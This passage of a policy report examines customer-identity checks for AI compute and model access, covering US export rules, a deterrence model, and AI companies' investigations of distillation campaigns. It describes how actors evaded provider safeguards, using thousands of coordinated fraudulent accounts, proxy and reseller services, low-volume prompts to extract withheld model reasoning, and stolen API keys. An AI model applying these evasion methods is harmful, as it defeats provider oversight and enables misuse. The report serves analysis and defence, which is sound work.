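The comment period closed in April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended its instructions on training reports and foreign resellers. The government could still have finalized the requirement for basic identity checks, because it rested on Trump's own 2021 order.

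### The law in December 2026

Since then, US policy on rented compute has focused on China and worked mainly through controls on chips. The most important measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is only a few weeks old. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect ownership. According to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve such companies must identify the end users.

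The rule took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final" rule, so it already applies while the bureau collects comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre can also come to need a licence after the chips have arrived, if it takes on new customers. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

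The threshold works differently from Egan and Heim's. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Each chip in the worked example scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. A Chinese company that rented all 1,000 would exceed it on the first day, even though a month's use of them comes to only 1 percent of 10²⁶ operations.

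The score measures capacity, so a customer can't stay under the limit by renting for a shorter time, and the provider doesn't need to estimate utilisation. The bureau adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading chips over several buildings.

An earlier rule, in force since 15 January 2026, attached customer checks to the sale of chips to China. It covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, according to the Federal Register. Previously the bureau presumed that it would refuse such exports. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets conditions that include know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The exporter must also list the buyer's intended remote users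 who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

Ownership matters in these rules because a Chinese company can operate through a subsidiary abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security has confirmed in guidance that Chinese-headquartered firms need a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). A broader rule extended export restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, so exporters could no longer rely on a customer's absence from the list. The bureau suspended that rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Unless the bureau extended the suspension, exporters must again check their customers for ties to listed companies.

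The November rule controls chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it does not seem to cover a provider that keeps its chips in an American data centre and rents them to a Chinese customer over the internet. Two bills address this kind of access.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use as it does physical exports. It would cover foreign persons who reach a controlled item through a network connection when this poses a serious risk to national security, according to BillTrack50's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. A companion bill has been before the same committee since December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. In mid-November, Tang still listed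 House passage as the bill's latest progress.

The more modest Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said that it would give companies the legal clarity to do so. Unlike banks, providers would have no duty to report. A provider that never examined its customers would have nothing to report and would not break any rule. The bill's sponsors still saw a need to make voluntary reports possible, which suggests that the government never completed the 2024 proposal.

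### Objections

A customer might avoid a threshold by dividing work among several providers. Banks have long faced this problem, which they call structuring. When US law made them report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments into smaller amounts. Egan and Heim argue that developers of the largest models want big groups of closely connected chips, so scattering the work would put them at a real disadvantage. They also want providers to share information about customers who buy from several of them. Competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals, though US authorities have said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A technique called private set intersection could let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

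This reply is fairly convincing for training but weaker for running a finished model, because separate copies can work in different places without communicating. A customer who spreads accounts over several providers would also look ordinary to each of them, even when the same card pays for every account.

Shell companies are a harder problem because they can hide a customer's real owners. Some people who commented on the Commerce Department's early plans thought identity checks would be useless, since capable hackers would evade them. Egan and Heim hoped a rule requiring companies to report their owners to the government would help, but the Treasury has since dropped it for American companies. Cloud providers would now have to ask customers who owns them, and would have fewer records to check the answers against.

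Egan and Heim's other suggestion has held up better. Government investigators could examine many of the largest compute customers individually because there are so few of them. But a real business can still conceal the end user. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms and, according to Tang, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Checking such a company's name and registration would correctly identify a Singapore business. To learn who benefits from the chips, a supplier also has to ask who rents from the company, as the November rule now requires.

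Strict American rules could also drive customers to foreign clouds. Businesses raised this concern about the 2024 proposal, although it did not apply to the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. Egan and Heim answer that American companies own most of the world's large data centres, and that the United States can withhold chips from countries and companies that refuse to cooperate. In the longer run, they favour an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards for governments. Heim and colleagues think the scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it.

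The November rule puts the threat to withhold chips into practice and applies to data centres around the world that use those chips, so it is stronger than a rule that covers only US providers. It gives much less leverage over a Chinese cloud provider that uses Chinese chips, and the threat becomes less effective as Chinese chips improve.

Customer checks may also conflict with privacy law. Commenters asked how the 2024 proposal would fit with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a similar law in California. The Bureau of Industry and Security believed that these laws either did not protect the information to be collected or had exceptions that allowed collecting it. No court tested that view, because the proposal never took effect.

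Egan and Heim point out that a provider can measure compute without looking at a customer's code or data. The identity file is more sensitive than that measurement because it could hold the home addresses and ID numbers of a company's owners and managers. A high threshold would limit such files to a few large companies. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to collect less information about each person but from far more people, including Americans, since a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking.

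A more basic weakness of a high threshold is that most of the misuse that payment records might expose needs very little compute. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models that already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons do not need massive computing power, and they leave such risks to other safeguards. They argue that lowering the threshold enough to include every AI model would burden the industry and overwhelm the government with information.

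The table shows the scale of the mismatch. Someone who rents eight chips for a month to run an open-weight model uses about one twelve-thousandth of 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be $11,520, similar to that of a small software company. A fraudster or the operator of a nudify service might need even less computing power. The November rule would not apply to them either, unless they were linked to one of the countries it covers and rented hundreds of chips.

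A compute threshold can help a government find the few organisations that train the most powerful models, or Chinese companies that rent chips in bulk. To identify the people behind ordinary misuse, cloud providers would also need to check small customers, as the 2024 proposal intended for foreigners. Those checks would cost more in total and would catch only people who rent from a provider that does them properly.

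## What theory predicts about identification and deterrence

One argument for checking customers' identities is that people who can be identified will be less willing to misuse a service. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes know-your-customer checks as a deterrent to malicious use. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would have to get past the identity check to gain access. The company could cut off anyone it caught trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and that person would have to pass the check again to return.

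*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that societies prevent severe harm either by making it impossible, as when police intercept an attack, or by making it unappealing, as with the threat of prison. AI could weaken this deterrent by helping people avoid surveillance, though it may also help investigators. The paper suggests that AI companies vet people who want access to dangerous capabilities much as banks vet customers, by asking for government ID, checking names against lists of known terrorists and looking at past use.

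Both papers treat identity checks as one layer of protection among several, and neither measures how many people the checks deter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) more confidently calls such checks on computing power a natural extension of their "success in finance", a claim that assumes they work in banking.

For a check to deter someone, several things have to be true:

- The company notices the misuse and works out which accounts belong to the same actor.
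- The identity on file is that of the person responsible, and not of a theft victim or someone paid to lend their name.
- Something follows that the misuse actor would rather avoid.
- The misuse actor expects all this before acting.
- No other service offers much the same result without the risk.

### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker offered a way to combine these conditions. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than what they could get by using their time and money in another way. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome to that person, weighted by its probability:

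expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is what the person gains from the offence, f is the penalty expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the value the person places on a given sum. Someone who is indifferent to risk cares only about the average outcome, so the formula reduces to Y − pf. For an AI service it helps to separate out the cost of access, which includes the price of an account and the trouble of passing a check. Such a person misuses the service if

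gain > cost of access + (probability of a penalty × size of the penalty)

The probability of a penalty is itself a product:

probability of a penalty = chance of linking × chance of naming × chance of a consequence

Each chance depends on the step before it having succeeded, and "linking" here includes noticing the misuse. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of research on crime, also describes the certainty of punishment as a series of conditional probabilities, from arrest to conviction and beyond.

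Suppose someone would gain $5,000 from misusing an AI service, pay $200 for access and lose $50,000 if punished. The penalty deters them if the chance of punishment is above 9.6 percent, since 9.6 percent of $50,000 is $4,800, the profit they would otherwise make. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | Linking | Naming | Consequence | Probability of a penalty | Expected penalty |
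|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step works fairly well | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51.2% | $25,600 |
| Company rarely notices the misuse | 5% | 80% | 80% | 3.2% | $1,600 |
| Most identities are stolen or borrowed | 80% | 5% | 80% | 3.2% | $1,600 |
| Actor is beyond the reach of the courts | 80% | 80% | 2% | 1.3% | $640 |

Only the actor in the top row gives up. If most identities are stolen, the probability of punishment is only 5 percent, even if the company links accounts perfectly and the courts punish everyone they have a name for. Money spent on the steps that already work well is therefore largely wasted. An AI company that buys a better document scanner gains little deterrence if the people misusing its service live in countries that will not prosecute them.

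A provider can close an account without knowing the owner's name, so the expected cost of closure is a separate term, equal to the chance of linking multiplied by what the closure costs the actor. This is a few dollars for one cheap account, but it becomes important for people who need thousands of accounts.

### Certainty and severity

In the simple version of the model, a 1 percent chance of losing $500,000 deters as well as a 10 percent chance of losing $50,000. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be a tiny chance of an enormous penalty, because catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing. Applied to AI misuse, that would mean a few prosecutions with enormous penalties and little effort to find other offenders.

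Real offenders don't seem to respond that way. Becker noted that judges commonly believe the probability of punishment matters more than its severity, and cited early studies of seven American felonies that supported this view. Those studies compared crime and punishment across states. Nagin considers this generation of research unreliable because crime rates also influence punishment, so the studies could not separate cause from effect.

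He finds five later studies more convincing. In a randomised trial, people with unpaid court fines were much more likely to pay when threatened with imminent jail, even for a short time. In California, where a third "strike" meant 25 years or more in prison, people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with one. The extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented. The other three studies found no convincing effect on offending from longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, or from the harsher penalties that begin at adulthood. In one of them, young men's estimate of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached adulthood, but their reported behaviour did not clearly change.

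From this and from research on policing, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. In a review of how people perceive risk, NSI (2024) similarly ranks certainty as most important, followed by speed and then severity. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary crime in places where police can arrest people. It probably applies best to misuse actors under the same legal system as the company, and least well to those abroad.

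Account closures are quick and can be close to certain, which should help them deter misuse, but Nagin stresses that certainty deters only if it leads to something distasteful. The fine-payment trial worked because people feared jail, whereas a ban that costs $5 to undo is hardly distasteful. Losing the only identity with which one can open an account is worse, so OpenAI's limit of one verification per person could deter more than an ordinary ban.

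Identifying people may also help deter misuse when nobody goes to court. Arrest can damage a person's standing with friends, family and employers whatever the sentence, and Nagin suggests this is one reason certainty has such a strong effect. Someone banned under a false name does not face that damage.

People can respond only to the risk they perceive. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how often their checks identify anyone, so newcomers have to guess, and some may overestimate the risk and stay away. Someone who has already lost several accounts without further consequences can judge the risk better and is unlikely to be deterred.

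### Why rare misuse produces many false alarms

Linking depends on telling people who misuse a service from everyone else, which is difficult when they are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a check catches 90 percent of the malicious accounts but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The check flags 900 malicious accounts and 99,990 others, so only about one flagged account in 112 is malicious.

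False alarms weaken deterrence. If the company has staff to investigate only 10,000 of those alarms and picks them at random, it will find about 89 malicious accounts. A malicious user's chance of being caught falls from 90 percent to 9 percent, even though the check is just as accurate. The company could instead ban everyone it flagged, but it would lose almost 100,000 lawful customers.

Requiring a second signal can greatly reduce mistaken flags. Suppose the company acts only when a payment check and a separate check on behaviour both flag an account, and each has the accuracy given above. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two checks together flag 810 malicious accounts and about 1,000 lawful ones. Shah and colleagues recommend combining methods of detection for this reason, but they describe the methods' failures as only "somewhat decorrelated". Payment signals can easily be wrong together.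 A student living abroad may have a foreign card, an address that does not match it and a connection from a third country, all for innocent reasons. If the second check also flags 20 percent of the lawful customers flagged by the first, nearly 20,000 lawful accounts remain flagged.

The company can also check fewer people. If 50,000 accounts ask for a risky capability, including 500 of the malicious accounts, running the original check on only those 50,000 produces 450 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

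| Illustrative check | Malicious accounts flagged | Lawful accounts flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, all 10 million accounts | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Two signals with unrelated mistakes | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Two signals whose mistakes overlap | 810 | 19,998 | 4% |
| One signal, 50,000 accounts seeking a risky capability | 450 | 495 | 48% |

The narrower check does nothing about the other 500 malicious accounts. It suits dangerous activities that few people have a lawful reason to come close to, and it leaves enough time to examine each case properly. The high compute threshold that Egan and Heim proposed has the same advantage, and Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could adopt more thorough checks from other industries for customers that large.

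Payment data can also improve the odds if each misuse actor has many accounts. Suppose the 1,000 malicious accounts belong to 50 actors with 20 accounts each, and the company uses a much more cautious test. It catches only 10 percent of malicious accounts but wrongly flags just 0.01 percent of lawful ones, or about 1,000 accounts. If the test catches each malicious account independently, it will find at least one account for 88 percent of the actors, because 1 − 0.9²⁰ is 0.88. A shared card may then lead to that actor's other accounts. This supports using payment records to link accounts more than it supports using them to pick out suspicious customers in the first place.

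The company's response to an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be right. If 99 of 100 flagged customers are innocent, the company could ask for more evidence or, as Shah and colleagues suggest, switch them to a weaker model. Closing an account makes more sense after several independent signals indicate misuse.

### The cost of replacing accounts

A misuse actor who runs many accounts can treat closures as a running cost:

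daily cost = number of accounts × price of each ÷ days each one lasts

If the actor runs 20,000 accounts that last ten days on average, it must replace 2,000 accounts a day. This costs $10,000 a day at $5 per account and $100,000 a day at $50. The number of accounts matches that of the proxy network Anthropic described, but the prices and the lifespan are illustrative.

Under the formula, a company can raise the cost by making accounts more expensive, for example by requiring a document that works only once, or by closing them sooner. Halving an account's lifespan to five days has the same effect as doubling its price. Faster detection would spare lawful customers an identity check, provided it did not produce more false alarms.

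Whether a cost of $10,000 a day deters the network depends on how much its accounts earn. If each account earns $1 a day, the network earns $20,000 a day and keeps half of it when accounts cost $5. At $50 per account, it loses $80,000 a day and closes, or at least shrinks to the accounts that earn most. It breaks even at $10. An identity check that raised the price from $2 to $8 would quadruple the actor's costs without stopping the business.

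The calculation also assumes that the actor pays. Stolen accounts and cards pass much of the cost to the victims, so checking whether the card belongs to the customer may matter more to such a network than a higher price.

### Open-weight models as the outside option

In Becker's model, people compare an offence with their alternatives. For many people who misuse AI services, the obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which requires no account. Monitoring and bans depend on control over access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer permanently gives up that control by publishing a model's files. AISI found that the safeguards built into the open models it tested were barely an obstacle.

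Suppose the misuse actor who can gain $5,000 from a closed model could instead gain $4,000 from an open one that costs $200 to run, leaving $3,800. The actor will now leave the closed service once access and expected penalties together exceed $1,200. With access at $200 and a penalty of $50,000, any chance of punishment above 2 percent is enough. But the actor will have moved to the open model rather than stopped, which is called displacement. Raising the chance of punishment on the closed service further, even to 50 percent, would achieve nothing more, because the actor will already have left. These figures are also illustrative, but in general payment controls can remove at most the advantage of the closed model over the best open one.

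That advantage is a matter of months. In AISI's computer security tests, the leading open models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind by October. AISI and Barry used different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

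Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months from January to May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) found the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

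Open models are capable of serious harm even under the longer estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Misuse actors also have little financial reason to stay with closed models. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 or $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

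Running a large open model may still leave a payment record with a cloud provider, but running a smaller one on the user's own computer does not. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best closed models from a year earlier or less.

Checks at AI companies will therefore mostly shift the production of phishing messages and fake images to open models. Checks can do more when no open model has the capability yet, because a misuse actor who is turned away has to wait, which gives defenders time to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree never to release the files of models with the skill of an expert virologist. If that agreement held, misuse actors would have no open model with that skill to switch to, and identity checks on the remaining models would be much more useful.

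### Four kinds of misuse actor

A *casual offender*, such as someone tempted to make a fake nude image of a colleague, gains little and has probably not prepared a false identity. Being asked for a passport may be enough to stop them. A person with a job and a family nearby also has a lot to lose from exposure, even without legal punishment. Theory predicts that checks deter this group most, unless a service without checks is just as easy to find.

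*Profit-seeking sellers* will accept bans and occasional fines as business expenses while their income exceeds them. If they sell an abusive service to the public, payment companies can reduce that income directly, without anyone identifying the owner. Imagine a nudify site that takes in $40,000 a month and spends $10,000. If losing card payments cut its sales by 80 percent, it would take in $8,000 and run at a loss. How much such sites actually lose would have to be measured.

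A *reseller* of model access can pass its costs on to its customers. If it has 50,000 customers, an account bill of $10,000 a day comes to 20 cents each, which few would notice. A bill of $100,000 a day comes to $2 each, or about $60 a month, and customers who came for a low price might leave. Some would pay the official price if the AI company served their country, and others would turn to open models. The reseller's customers are hard to deter in any other way, because the AI company does not know they exist.

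A *state-backed group* faces almost no chance of a consequence if its own government protects it. It can also afford front companies and supply genuine documents from people willing to lend them. Heim and colleagues think providers may need more involved checks against well-resourced customers who hide their identity. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A state-backed group that rents access from an American company is more exposed, because the company can still watch what the group does and cut it off. Identifying the group then mainly helps the company close the group's accounts together and warn other companies. The threat of being named is unlikely to stop the group from trying.

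## What AI companies' investigations found

Deterrence depends on how well companies can link accounts and name the people behind them. A few AI companies have published investigations that partly explain how they did this. The companies relied mostly on the content and timing of the accounts' requests, and on the technical data attached to them. Payment data appears in one of the cases below, where it helped to link accounts but not to name anyone behind them.

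### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Many of the requests would have looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with clear reasoning, which an ordinary customer might well write. Anthropic had to look at the accounts together to recognise the misuse, which became clear when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

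Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a more thinly spread campaign in July 2026. Its aim was to extract "protected reasoning", a model's internal record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the campaign's pattern, according to *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). That averages four prompts each, few enough for any one user to pass as someone trying out the service. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

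Google reported a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. CyberScoop reported in July that Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Claude.

The US government has made broader accusations. In April a White House memo alleged that Chinese campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In September a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused in February.

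### How companies linked accounts and named actors

OpenAI also publishes reports on scams, hacking and covert propaganda, and is often cautious about saying who was responsible. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "likely" job scam from Cambodia, spam comments "apparently" from the Philippines, and propaganda efforts "potentially linked" with Russia and Iran. Knowing the country of origin may help to explain an operation, but it isn't enough for police to identify a suspect.

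Scammers' chatbot prompts can reveal a lot about their victims. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one network often approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine, replying to their social media posts about golf. Such details could help warn potential victims even when nobody can name the scammers.

OpenAI's later report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a propaganda operation called "Tech and Tariffs". One of its accounts had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in an earlier operation had also shared, but OpenAI decided that this was not enough to link the two operations conclusively. A shared payment card would be stronger evidence, because two strangers are much less likely to pay with the same card than to copy the same public image.

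The table compares the evidence in the cases where a company has said something about how it linked accounts or operations, or whom it held responsible.

| Case | Evidence of a link | Who was behind it | Role of payment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek campaign (Anthropic) | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods | Specific researchers, through request metadata | Helped to link accounts |
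| Moonshot campaign (Anthropic) | Not described separately | Moonshot, through metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff | None cited |
| MiniMax campaign (Anthropic) | Not described separately | MiniMax, through metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans | None cited |
| July 2026 campaign (OpenAI) | Prompts with a similar extraction pattern | People working for Moonshot, for a "core cluster" only; no evidence published | None cited |
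| "Tech and Tariffs" and an earlier operation (OpenAI) | Some of the same images | No conclusive connection | None cited for this link |

Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three of its attributions. Besides the evidence in the table, it compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic cites payment methods only for the DeepSeek campaign, which accounted for about 1 percent of the exchanges the company counted. It also describes how it identified who was behind the two much larger campaigns, but doesn't mention payments.

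Even in the DeepSeek case, the shared payment methods may have belonged to a proxy service, since Anthropic says the three companies reached Claude through such services. If so, they show that one proxy service funded the accounts, not that DeepSeek paid for them. Because proxy services mix traffic from different customers, some of the linked accounts could also have carried requests from people with no connection to DeepSeek.

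Metadata may have been more revealing because it comes from the person sending the request. A researcher can have an intermediary pay and still send requests from their own software. Anthropic does not disclose which metadata it used. The method may become less reliable because, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, some services that combine access to several models automatically obscure information about their users.

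The agencies also recommend that AI companies compare what an account pays for its subscription with how much it uses the service, and watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum. Neither check requires the customer's name. The checks could expose a premium subscription shared by a team of developers, a practice the agencies attribute to the Chinese companies. They could also flag a single customer who uses the service heavily, so they are a better reason to investigate an account than to ban it.

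### Replies, and what happened after the naming

The day after Anthropic's disclosure, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported no response from the accused companies. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit, which would have given the companies a chance to contest the evidence in court. Many online commentators were unsympathetic, pointing out that Anthropic had itself faced accusations over how it collected data, including a case about scraping Reddit content.

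Moonshot also did not comment when the White House accused it of distillation in July. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). After the agencies' advisory in September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. Anthropic agrees that distillation is widely used and often legitimate, but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms.

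Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for connecting the July campaign to Moonshot and refused to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI was also unsure whether all the activity it had seen was related. OpenAI may have good reason for secrecy, since an actor who knew which mistake had exposed them could avoid repeating it.

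If the accusations are correct, Moonshot did not stop after Anthropic named it in February. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory alleges that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, and OpenAI's accusation concerns activity in July. Moonshot might have done more if nobody had named it, but its behaviour is roughly what Becker's model predicts for an actor that gains a lot and expects little punishment. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has since threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies, which would increase the punishment for being caught.

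The gain from distillation may be very large. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports an estimate from Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, that Chinese companies could stay 6 to 12 months behind American ones for 5 to 10 percent of the spending. This is a politician's figure, not a measurement. But if distillation saves a company even a few million dollars, the company can afford to lose thousands of cheap accounts.

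### Where the accounts came from

Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies have to get access some other way. In February, Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through programmes for education, security research and startups, and it tightened verification for all three. Such programmes often give discounts or free credit, so an account opened through one may leave little or no payment record.

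A proxy's accounts can also come from several sources at once. Anthropic found networks spread across its own API and outside cloud platforms, so closing one route did not close the others. According to Johnson, Google's security experts and others described black and grey markets where Chinese companies buy individual ChatGPT and Claude accounts by the thousand.

The audit of shadow APIs by Zhang and colleagues is a rare source of information about the sellers. Of 92 projects from two AI conferences in 2024 whose public code used a language model's API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The wider search that identified the 17 services also found 187 papers that had used them, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

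Most of the researchers who wrote the papers worked in places such as China, where they could not buy access to some of the models directly. Their aim was usually research, even if they broke an AI company's terms. An AI company that shuts down a proxy to stop distillation or crime will therefore also cut off some people who were using the model harmlessly.

Low prices explain only part of the demand for proxies. Qian described proxies that charge a small fraction of the official price, but the three sellers that Zhang and colleagues tested in detail charged 71, 100 and 109 percent of OpenAI's price for GPT-5. Some customers apparently pay full price or more because they cannot buy access through official channels.

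The sellers' payment arrangements would make them hard to reach through Visa or Mastercard:

| Arrangement | Number of the 17 services |
|---|---|
| Accepts Alipay or WeChat | 16 |
| Accepts USDT, a stablecoin | 3 |
| Accepts PayPal | 1 |
| Accepts credit cards | 1 |
| Pays the money to an individual | 15 |
| Pays the money to a company | 2 |

Alipay and WeChat are much better placed than a card network to find out who runs these services. An American investigator would usually need help from a Chinese payment firm or the Chinese authorities. The 15 services that pay individuals are also the ones without a transparent operator, so the name on the payment account may be the best lead.

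There can be several intermediaries between the customer and the AI company. One service that Zhang and colleagues tested bought access from more than 54 suppliers, some of which did not disclose their own sources. The AI company might find a supplier's account and, through it, the shadow API, but the shadow API may not have kept a record of the customer.

Sometimes the request never reaches the company whose model the customer paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of seller and model by comparing the style of the answers with that of known models. Eleven did not match the advertised model. At two of the three sellers, "GPT-5" answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The test was 96 percent accurate in a trial where the researchers knew the correct results. OpenAI would have no record of a customer whose requests went to GLM, however good its identity checks.

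### Why the provider sees someone else's payment

Resellers buy API credit in bulk and sell access in small amounts, so the AI company can't match a customer's payment to that customer's prompts. Suppose 40 customers each send a reseller the equivalent of $10 through Alipay. The reseller buys $300 of API credit with one card and keeps the remaining $100. The AI company sees a single $300 payment, in a different currency and on a different day, and the prompts of 40 people under one account.

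Even with both sets of payment records, an investigator could not tell which customer wrote the prompt that had caused concern. Alipay could list the 40 customers and the AI company could produce the prompt, but linking the two would require the reseller's own logs. If the reseller had spread the requests over many accounts, the AI company would also have to work out which accounts belonged together before it knew how much harm anyone had done.

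When someone uses a stolen API key, the payment record leads to the victim, who may have passed an identity check long before the theft. The AI company is more likely to notice a sudden change in how the account is used than unusual payments. Microsoft has sued people over stolen access to its AI services. This case is covered with the other court cases below.

The published investigations leave the scale of such theft unclear. Anthropic's total of 24,000 fraudulent accounts does not distinguish between those opened with false details, bought from someone else or funded with stolen cards. A count of leaked keys would not show the scale either, because owners cancel some keys before anyone misuses them, and a single active key can supply many users. To measure the problem, AI companies would have to report how many thefts they confirmed and how much the thieves used each account.

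### Mass bans and card limits

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has banned thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, removing whole networks at once, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI aims to leave distillers with less data and make their work slower and more expensive. Banning a whole network should disrupt its operator more than closing accounts one at a time, because it leaves no spare accounts to continue the work.

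The number of bans doesn't show whether the policy is succeeding. It would rise if OpenAI became better at finding misuse, but also if misuse increased or the same people kept returning. When Anthropic banned accounts in the distillation campaigns, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. An operator who lost 1,000 accounts a week and replaced them all would add 52,000 bans a year to the total.

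Around 2 November, OpenAI also began to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) by 机器之心, another Chinese technology outlet. The limit requires no identity document and targets one of the signs that Anthropic found in the DeepSeek campaign. A network operator could still spread accounts over more cards, at extra cost. A family or small business with one card might run into the limit.

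Six days later, many users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts. Some had resold API credit or shared subscriptions, but others said they had only used the service themselves. 机器之心 found no public explanation from OpenAI at the time, and the connection to the card limit was speculation. OpenAI had mistakenly banned at least one user before, a security researcher accused of "Cyber Abuse", then apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

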